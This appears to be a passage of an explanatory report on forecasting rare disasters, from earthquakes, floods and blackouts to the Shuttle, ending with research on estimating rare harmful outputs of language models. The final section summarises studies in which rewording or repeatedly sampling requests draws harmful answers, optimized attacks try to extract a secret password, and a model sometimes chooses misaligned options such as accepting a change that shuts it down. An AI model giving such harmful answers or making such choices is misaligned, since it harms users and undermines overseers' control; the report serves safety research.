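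Late on 5 April, residents felt two more strong tremors. Many families in the area traditionally went outside after a tremor, but relatives later testified that some had stayed inside because of the reassurance. At 3:32 the next morning, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck, killing 309 people.

No forecast could have justified evacuating the city. After the tremor on 30 March, there was the usual 5% chance of a larger earthquake within a week. Only about 1 in 100 of these larger earthquakes would reach magnitude 6.1, so the chance of one that big was about 1 in 2,000. The earthquake killed a number of people equal to about 0.4% of the city's population, which put the average resident's risk of death that week at about 2 in a million. Even at €5 million per life, avoiding that risk by leaving home for the week was worth about €11 a person. The true chance may have been several times higher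 without changing the conclusion. In 2010 Thomas van Stiphout and colleagues used a more detailed model and also concluded that evacuations are rarely cost-effective and that officials should concentrate on the weakest buildings.

Going outside for a few hours after a strong tremor is much less disruptive, and people in old stone houses had far more to gain from it than the average resident. Officials failed to communicate this. They could have said that the risk was small but higher than usual, and that anyone in a weak building might prefer to sleep elsewhere.

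In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, although news reports often said that the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

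In 2011, an international commission appointed by the Italian government recommended that authorities regularly publish short-term earthquake probabilities and separate the job of estimating a risk from that of deciding what to do about it. The two jobs had been mixed at L'Aquila, where the official who wanted to calm the public spoke for the scientists before they had met.

### A late alert in Valencia

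Spain's weather agency, AEMET, forecast dangerous rain in the Valencia region days ahead and issued a red warning, its highest level, at about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024. The town of Turís received more than 770 mm of rain that day, including a national record of about 185 mm in one hour. AEMET did not forecast the exact amount, but its warning was correct and early.

The University of Valencia had cancelled classes, but most other people went to work. Around midday, the authority that monitors the region's rivers reported high water in the Poyo ravine, which is usually dry and runs through densely populated suburbs. The flow fell in the early afternoon and then rose very quickly. At 6:43 p.m. the authority emailed emergency officials that the flow had reached almost 1,700 cubic metres a second.

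The regional government was responsible for alerting the public. Its emergency committee had been meeting since 5 p.m. but did not send an alert to mobile phones until 8:11 p.m. By then the water had swept through several towns, some of which had received little rain. People had drowned on ground floors, in their cars, and in underground garages where they had gone to save their cars. The alert included an instruction to avoid travel but none to go upstairs. More than 220 people died in the province.

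The regional government blamed the river authority for sending no message about the ravine's rise between about 4:15 and 6:43 p.m. The national government replied that the measurements were available online throughout and that the region did not need them to send an alert. Regional officials did go more than two hours without a clear message about the ravine, which was a failure to pass on information. But they had had a red warning since the morning, and telling people to stay on upper floors for an evening causes so little disruption that the cost-loss rule would justify it even at a very low probability of flooding. A judge investigating the deaths wrote in 2025 that the alert was late and its content wrong. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, who had spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant, announced his resignation a year after the flood.

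### A night-time flood in Texas

The Guadalupe River in Kerr County, Texas, runs past summer camps and caravan parks. Early in the afternoon of 3 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch, which means that flooding is possible. The agency expected up to 5–7 inches of rain in isolated places, and some received more than 10. At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning for the county that set off alerts on mobile phones, and at 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency. Near the town of Hunt, the river rose about 8 m in 45 minutes.

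The flood killed more than 130 people across central Texas, most of them in Kerr County. The forecast underestimated the rain, but the first warning came about three hours before the worst of the flood. Most people were asleep, mobile coverage was poor along parts of the river, and the girls at Camp Mystic, a summer camp where 27 campers and counsellors died, had no phones with them.

Local officials added little to the federal warnings in those hours. The county's emergency coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked a dispatcher to alert residents through the county's own system, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the alert about an hour later, and others only after the river had peaked. The county had considered flood sirens for years but had failed to get the money. Downstream,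 the town of Comfort sounded its sirens, and nobody there died. Gizmodo reports that the disaster renewed calls for a proper monitoring system in the county.

False alarms may have contributed to the deaths. According to The Independent, the local weather office had issued more than a dozen flash flood warnings in the previous two months, and a water researcher suggested that people who had received several without seeing danger might dismiss the next one. This is plausible but unproven, and it could not explain deaths among people who never received a warning.

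### Agreeing on actions in advance

In both floods, officials lost time deciding what to do after they already had enough information to act. One remedy is to agree on the actions beforehand and tie each to a threshold. A riverside town might use these invented figures:

| Action | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Act when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an official awake overnight | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
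| Move people out of the campsite | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Evacuate the lowest streets | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

Cheap actions start early, while the forecast is still uncertain, and make the expensive ones quicker to carry out if the event becomes more likely. The plan should also name who acts, so that a dispatcher at 4 a.m. does not need to find a supervisor first.

Staged public warnings, such as yellow, amber and red, follow the same logic. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as levels of risk, like fire-danger ratings, because people lose faith most quickly in yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Stating a probability may also help. In winter-weather experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people were more likely to follow advice that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather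 Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But stages do not help if nobody connects them to actions, as Valencia's red warning showed. At Blatten, officials tied the warning directly to an evacuation.

Aid organisations also agree on funding plans in advance, so that a forecast can release money before a disaster. Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) reports that in 2025 such plans were activated 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani struck Madagascar in February 2026, the Malagasy Red Cross activated part of its plan and brought warnings and evacuation help to at least 80,000 people.

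### How much of the world has warnings

In 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for early-warning systems to protect everyone on Earth within five years. The resulting initiative, Early Warnings for All, has a deadline of the end of 2027 (WMO, 2023). In November 2026, 136 countries, or 70%, reported having a system that covers several hazards. *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (WMO, 2025) had put the figure at 119, or 60%, and found that only 43% of small island developing states had such a system.

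Countries with more complete early warning systems have a death rate from disasters 6.1 times lower than countries with limited ones, Global Issues reports. Warnings probably explain only part of this difference, because richer countries also have stronger buildings and better hospitals. The number of countries with warning systems is also weak evidence of whether a warning reaches each person in time. Spain and the United States both had advanced weather services and could send alerts to mobile phones.

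The whole warning chain, from detection to evacuation, worked in July 2025 after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within 10 minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and officials in the Galápagos moved more than 2,300 out of danger hours before waves of about 1.3 m arrived. Tsunamis suit this kind of planning because the earthquake has already happened, the waves' travel time is known, and people only need to move uphill for a few hours.

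A successful warning can also have side effects. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* followed 580,000 phones during the wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. After the first alerts, the number of phones connected in the warned areas fell by 80% within an hour and a half. Many people also left areas that had received no warning, which could have blocked the roads for those in danger. Later messages had less effect, perhaps partly because most people had already gone.

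### Why slow threats are harder to act on

Protecting people from the collapse of an ocean current would mean changing what farmers grow, how cities heat their buildings and where fishing fleets work, because evacuation isn't possible. These changes take decades and cost money long before they bring any benefit, and that delay raises the probability threshold in the cost-loss rule. If people discount future losses by 3% a year, a loss of 20 that occurs in 40 years counts as about 6 today, so protection that costs 1 is worthwhile only above a probability of 16%, instead of 5% without discounting. With a discount rate of 1%, the threshold is about 7%, so the choice of rate can matter as much as the forecast.

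The probability that the Atlantic circulation will collapse is much less certain than the probability of a storm. A weather service can check its storm forecasts against hundreds of past cases, but the modern Atlantic circulation has never collapsed. A minister who acts on a warning of collapse may leave office decades before anyone knows whether the warning was right.

ARIA, the British funding agency, has changed its plans for a North Atlantic early-warning system because of such problems. ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026) describes its programme team's discussions with people from government, finance, fisheries and climate security. The team had been asking when a climate system might tip and what would follow. The discussions moved it towards asking which decisions depend on better information about tipping, and by when each must be made.

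The new question is easier to work with because it does not need a date of collapse. As with the flood forecast, waiting for better data makes sense only while there is still time to act on it. A fisheries ministry that sets quotas every year can wait, but a city replacing its heating network this year is installing pipes that will last for 50 years, so even a rough probability of collapse could change what it builds.

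ARIA therefore now plans to link measurements of the ocean and the Greenland ice sheet to forecasts for the next few years to decades, and those forecasts to the choices of particular users. This replaces its earlier aim of producing a single alarm. ARIA acknowledges that a reliable warning of a tipping point may be impossible. It plans to test a first version of the system on a real decision in late 2027.

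## Applying the methods to engineered systems

Power grids behave more like natural hazards than any other engineered system does. A blackout can spread from one failed line across half a continent, much as a rupture spreads along a fault, and blackouts happen often enough for engineers to estimate the risk from past events. Spacecraft and nuclear reactors have too few catastrophic failures for this, so engineers must estimate their risk in other ways.

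### How often large blackouts happen

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of reported blackouts. At the rate they found for the western grid, about 243 blackouts of more than 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would occur in 200 years. About 18 of those would exceed 10,000 MW, or one every 11 years. The tail of the size distribution follows a power law with an exponent close to 1, so each doubling of size roughly halves the frequency.

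If we instead fit an exponential tail to the same record's counts above 500 MW and above 1,000 MW, we would expect a blackout of more than 10,000 MW about once in 40,000 years.

Blackout records from other countries also have heavy tails. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) gives exponents between about 0.6 and 0.9 for Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) reports similar results from seven years of outages across Europe.

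Averages are of little use to a grid operator because the tail is so heavy. Carreras and colleagues estimate that the average western blackout above 100 MW cuts off about 1,500 MW, but the average for a single year comes within 500 MW of that figure only 15% of the time. Large blackouts also do more total harm than medium ones, although they are rarer. If costs rise in proportion to size, blackouts above 1,000 MW cost more than twice as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If larger blackouts also last longer, as the researchers assume, they cost about 12 times as much in total. The lower estimate looks safer, because Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no significant link between size and duration.

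Hines and colleagues also found that large blackouts did not become rarer between 1984 and 2006, despite improvements in computing and control. They estimated the 100-year blackout for North America at 186,000 MW, three times the size of the August 2003 blackout, which cut off 50 million people. The estimate is very sensitive to the fitted exponent, 1.2 ± 0.1. With the rest of the fit unchanged, an exponent of 1.1 would raise the estimate to about 300,000 MW, and an exponent of 1.3 would lower it to about 125,000 MW.

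### Why grids stay near their limits

Dobson and colleagues attribute the heavy tail in blackout sizes to cascades. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. If each failure causes 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to an average of two failures, including the first. If each causes 0.9 others, the average total is ten. As the average number caused by each failure approaches 1, cascades of all sizes become possible and their sizes follow a power law.

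A grid with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts, so its owners have little reason to pay for upgrades as demand grows. Once demand uses up the spare capacity, blackouts become common and engineers strengthen the lines that failed. In a simulation of these opposing pressures, the load on the average line settled at about 70% of its limit, and the blackout sizes resembled those in the North American record. This is a form of self-organized criticality, as in the sandpile model, except that people make the adjustments.

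Preventing small outages can make large ones more common. In one simulation of a power grid, Dobson and colleagues stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small outages became rarer, but the grid then adjusted to a new balance, and large outages became more common. The researchers compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up for a huge one.

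The heavy tail in blackout sizes is better established than its explanation by self-organized criticality. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) derives a similar tail from the sizes of cities. When a cascade splits the grid into islands, the largest city in an island determines how much demand goes unmet, and city sizes also follow a power law. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* confirms the tail but finds that the times between blackouts do not fit a model in which they occur randomly at a constant rate, and presents this as evidence against self-organized criticality. Carreras and colleagues reply that a slowly changing rate fits the data, and that the timing of the triggers does not indicate how far a cascade will spread.

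One practical method works no matter who is right. Carreras and colleagues point out that small cascades are common enough for a large utility to estimate, from a single year of its own records, how many further failures each line failure causes. The utility can then calculate how often large cascades are likely to happen without waiting decades for them.

### Looking for slowing down in a grid

Grids are also a promising place to look for critical slowing down because modern sensors can report the voltage 30 times a second. A two-minute window therefore holds 3,600 readings. An ecologist taking weekly samples would need 69 years to collect as many.

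Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, put two small simulated grids under growing stress until they became unstable. They raised the power driving the only generator in one grid and raised demand in the other. Variance and autocorrelation rose minutes before the instability in both grids. For the larger grid, which had three generators, the researchers used 100 simulated collapses to fit a formula that estimates the time remaining from these two measures. The estimates were good on 20 further runs, especially near the end of each run. However, demand in these runs grew by more than 20% a minute, far faster than in a real grid, and every run ended in collapse.

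The researchers also tried the method on the blackout of 10 August 1996, which cut off 7.5 million customers in western North America. They scanned printed charts of the grid's frequency for about the last ten minutes before the blackout and found that both indicators had risen. Their formula would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the grid broke apart.

This is a hindcast of a single record that Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues chose because it ended in a blackout, so it can't show how often the method would give false alarms. They acknowledge that operators would first have to observe the indicators under normal conditions. The false alarm rate would have to be very low. If western blackouts above 10,000 MW come every 11 years and the method gave just one false alarm a week, operators would see about 570 false alarms for each real one.

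Later studies showed that the choice of measurement matters as much in grids as in lakes. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found that autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables, while the variance of the voltage where customers draw power rose consistently. Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba (2013), in *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements*, found the same consistent rise in a small grid approaching unstable oscillations. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) adds that some locations show no measurable sign. Engineers have an advantage over ecologists because they know the grid's equations and can calculate where to look. But these results come from simulations in which stress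 rises until the grid becomes unstable, and a grid that a sudden fault brings down may show no slowing beforehand.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years. It was also the first in Europe caused by a cascade of excessive voltage, so forecasters could not have estimated a base rate for it from earlier European blackouts. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its findings in March 2026.

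The cause involves reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it, such as long lines carrying little current, raises the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose for its neighbours.

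The times in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and the details come from *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) and Albustami and Taha's *The Iberian Blackout* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:07 | Power and voltage oscillate 0.63 times a second |
| 12:19–12:21 | A slower oscillation follows, about once every five seconds |
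| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current links to France and Morocco are now open |

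*A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) puts the time from a secure state to collapse at about 78 seconds. Power did not fully return to Spain until 4 a.m. the next day.

The two oscillations were the most visible sign before the blackout, but they would have been a poor basis for predicting it. A faulty signal from a single converter drove the first one, so it did not show that the grid was losing stability. Operators had damped both about ten minutes before the collapse, so an alarm based on damping would probably have indicated no danger by 12:30. French and Spanish operators also had a joint procedure for such oscillations, which suggests that the problem was familiar.

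The voltage was little more useful as a warning. It had varied noticeably since 10:30, but S&P Global reports that it was still within the operating range when it began its last rise. According to Digital Substation, the grid had also passed the standard security check, which tests whether it can lose any one component and keep running.

A warning about the safety margin would have been more useful. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its main lines, but Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that plants could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Operators manually controlled the shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, because operators had switched some reactors off when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Albustami and Taha report that manual control was too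 slow for the last 38 seconds.

Someone who knew all this at 12:25 could have said that one large plant disconnecting might set off others, but could not have predicted a blackout at 12:33. That risk was enough reason to reconnect the reactors, which costs very little compared with a national blackout. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

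Albustami and Taha have built a tool for this kind of warning. For each event that could happen next, it calculates the voltage that each plant's protective equipment would measure and reports which plants would disconnect. In a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time the protective equipment takes to act. But they designed it after the blackout, when the mechanism was already known. Before relying on it, operators would need to know how often it raises an alarm on ordinary days. They would also need accurate settings for each plant, and the panel found that many settings in Spain did not match the requirements.

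### Estimating failures that have never happened

A fault tree breaks a failure that nobody has seen into smaller failures that engineers can measure. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if the main pump and the backup pump both fail to start, and tests show that each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, engineers multiply the probabilities and find that both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. Where either of two failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is approximately correct when both are small. By combining many such steps, they can estimate risks much smaller than any they could measure directly.

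The weakest assumption in a fault tree is usually that failures are independent. Suppose each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100, and one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of oil. Both pumps then fail about 1 time in 900, which is 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a third identical pump would lower the estimate to 1 in a million if failures were independent, but a cause shared by all three would keep it near 1 in 1,000. A fault tree also leaves out any failure that the analysts did not think of.

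Near misses provide a partial check, because they show which combinations occur in practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme to analyse them in 1979. For each incident, analysts estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years include no meltdowns but 20 incidents in which a single safeguard remained, and that safeguard fails 1 time in 100. The estimated meltdown rate is 20 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. If analysts knew only that there had been no meltdowns, they could use the 3/n rule to conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 333. The near-miss estimate still depends on staff reporting their near misses, and on the last safeguard being independent of whatever disabled the others.

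### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

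Before the *Challenger* accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight, so it could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was 39% on the engineers' estimate and about one in a million on the managers'.

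The joint that failed on *Challenger* shows how a single cause can weaken two safeguards at once. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber rings, the second meant to hold if the first leaked. If each ring had a 1 in 300 chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 90,000. But the launch took place on an unusually cold morning, and the cold made both rings seal badly.

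Managers also misread near misses. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, and because those Shuttles returned safely, officials began to treat some erosion as acceptable. Feynman objected that the O-rings were not designed to erode at all. Before *Columbia*, insulating foam had also hit Shuttles on many flights without destroying one. NASA grew more confident after these flights, although an analyst who counts near misses would have raised the estimated risk after each one.

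### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresees, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling.

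Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse, because they add interactions. He also thought that such systems need people on the spot who can improvise when unforeseen interactions occur, and strict central procedures because of the tight coupling, but that an organisation can't fully have both.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied with studies of organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations do combine strict routines with local discretion. Carrier crews follow set procedures in normal operation, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and reward people who report their own mistakes.

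Both sides chose their cases by the outcome. Perrow studied accidents, while his critics studied organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war had occurred, which seemed to favour Perrow's critics, but Sagan found a series of alarming near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

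The replies show that good organisation can make accidents rarer, which matters more in practice than whether it can prevent them for ever. Perrow gave no rate, so his claim is hard to test. The methods of an aircraft carrier crew work best where people repeat the same task thousands of times and learn from small errors, but they protect less against a new combination of events. The Iberian blackout fits Perrow's description well, since the panel found no single cause and the last stage happened too fast for anyone to intervene. Yet ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) concludes that existing technology could prevent a repeat.

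### What carries over from natural hazards

Tail statistics can be applied to power grids but not to machines with few failures, and even for grids they assume that future failures will resemble past ones. A climate changes over decades, while engineers may redesign a machine after every accident. NASA analysts estimated in 2011 that the risk of loss was about 1 in 10 for the first Shuttle flights and about 1 in 90 for the last, so the overall rate of 2 losses in 135 flights is a poor estimate of the risk for either group. Spain's grid in 2025, with its many solar plants, was a different system from the grids where most recorded blackouts occurred.

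Unlike seismologists, engineers know the design of the system they study, can test a part until it breaks, and can disconnect a simulated power plant thousands of times to see what follows. The rare-event methods that copy the most dangerous runs of a climate model can also work on a simulated grid. But the simulation is based on the grid's design, and the actual grid may differ from it, as the settings of the Spanish plants did.

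Proper scores and the cost-loss rule need no change, because their mathematics does not depend on the hazard. They are harder to apply to engineered systems, since operators can often prevent the failures they forecast. Suppose a grid alarm sounds 100 times. Without intervention, 20 of those alarms would have been followed by a blackout, but operators prevent 18 of the blackouts. The record then shows two blackouts and 98 apparent false alarms, although only 80 were false. To score the alarm fairly, operators would have to save the state of the grid each time it sounds and simulate what would have happened if they had done nothing.

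Responding to a warning can also create a new danger. During the Iberian oscillations, Spanish operators connected 11 more lines and reduced exports to France. Both steps helped damp the oscillations but also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. A grid operator who acts on a warning changes the grid and so needs a new forecast, whereas acting on a hurricane forecast does not change the hurricane's course.

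## Estimating rare failures of AI systems

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but after release it may answer billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, developers can conclude from the 3/n rule only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate just under that would mean almost 3 million harmful answers in every billion. NASA had the same difficulty after 24 successful Shuttle flights, but an AI developer can run as many more tests as the computing budget allows.

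Repeating a query can reveal failures that a single try misses, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

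### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to forecast failures that a test set is too small to contain. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model gives the bad output. Researchers can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability of one particular output directly from the model.
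2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability cannot exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, so a straight line can be extended without reaching an impossible value.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, that share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next. Fit a straight line.
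4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

Suppose the fitted line is log-frequency = −1.5 × score − 10. For the worst of 1,000 queries, the log-frequency is log(1/1,000) = −6.9, so the score is −2.06 and p is about 0.0004. The table extends the line to larger numbers of queries.

| Number of queries | Log-frequency | Score of the worst query | Its probability of a bad output |
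|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −6.9 | −2.06 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | −9.2 | −0.53 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | −11.5 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 2.54 | 0.92 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no bad output, but a million queries of the same kind should include one that produces it almost every time.

The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the line were twice as steep but gave the same value for 1,000 queries, the forecast for a million would be 0.46 instead of 0.92. Fitting a straight line also assumes that the shape ξ of the tail is zero, and the rainfall example showed how much the largest values depend on ξ.

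To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. A bell curve fitted to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

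A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key terms. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Another test covered misaligned choices that a model might make without anyone asking for harm. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller when the test set contained no case above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18.

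Small risks can also add up even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten when they used 1,000 test queries.

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The method could fail in the same way this prediction would in many lakes, where the temperature drops suddenly in a layer below the shallow measurements.

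### When the forecast is too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors of this method mathematically and finds that it usually overestimates the worst case, even when the straight line is the right shape. This is partly because the forecast divides by the slope. In the example above, if the fitted slope is −1 instead of −1.5, the forecast score for a million queries is 2.3 too high. If it is −2, the score is only 1.2 too low. Slope errors of equal size in either direction therefore produce an overestimate on average, which is safer than an underestimate.

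The forecast can be much too low if the test set misses a rare kind of dangerous query. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, about 1 task in 650 was of a dangerous kind. A test set of 96 tasks had an 86% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 1,920 tasks would contain about three. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary tasks, and it can fit them well even though the dangerous kind is missing. Similarly, the AI weather model trained without strong cyclones made forecasts of ordinary weather that looked fine.

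Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. At each training step, a program randomly splits a pool of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, forecasts the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. This training often made a model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so the researchers blocked adjustments that would raise a query's risk.

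The main experiment used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a search program had optimized to extract the password. The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold. Training the model directly against leaks, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it less than 20-fold. The new training made leaks about as rare as direct training did, but changed the model's other behaviour far less.

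The other experiment used a program that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps. The new training improved the forecasts 14-fold there, and direct training against failures did about as well. The new training did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards. A check on an 8-billion-parameter language model used only three training runs and found a smaller gain than in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

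In both experiments, the training pools contained the same kinds of attack or trap as the final tests. The results therefore do not show that the remedy works for unanticipated kinds of dangerous query, the case in which the original forecast is most likely to be too low.

### Making rare outputs common

Another approach is importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studied a very simple version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random text makes a small language model produce one particular next word. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to the computing needed for about 65,000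 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the word.

Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to trigger the word, gave the best estimates. ARC also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extending its tail. This was less accurate, but it can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. ARC's example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

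These experiments were far from real use. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were random strings of words, and a developer worried about a single word could simply block it with a filter.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest words. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu's method, which approaches the rare output in stages, mostly did best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's method of extending the tail did better because it tended to overestimate. As with weather forecasts, the best choice depends on the harm each kind of error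 would cause.

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning applied rare-event methods to whole answers. In one, Angell and colleagues made a copy of each model and added a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original model. The original's failure rate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

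Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A developer who tests only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk. The 1 in 8 million figure is uncertain because the researchers checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary answers per request. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. The researchers tested it only on single questions, with models that do not reason before they answer.

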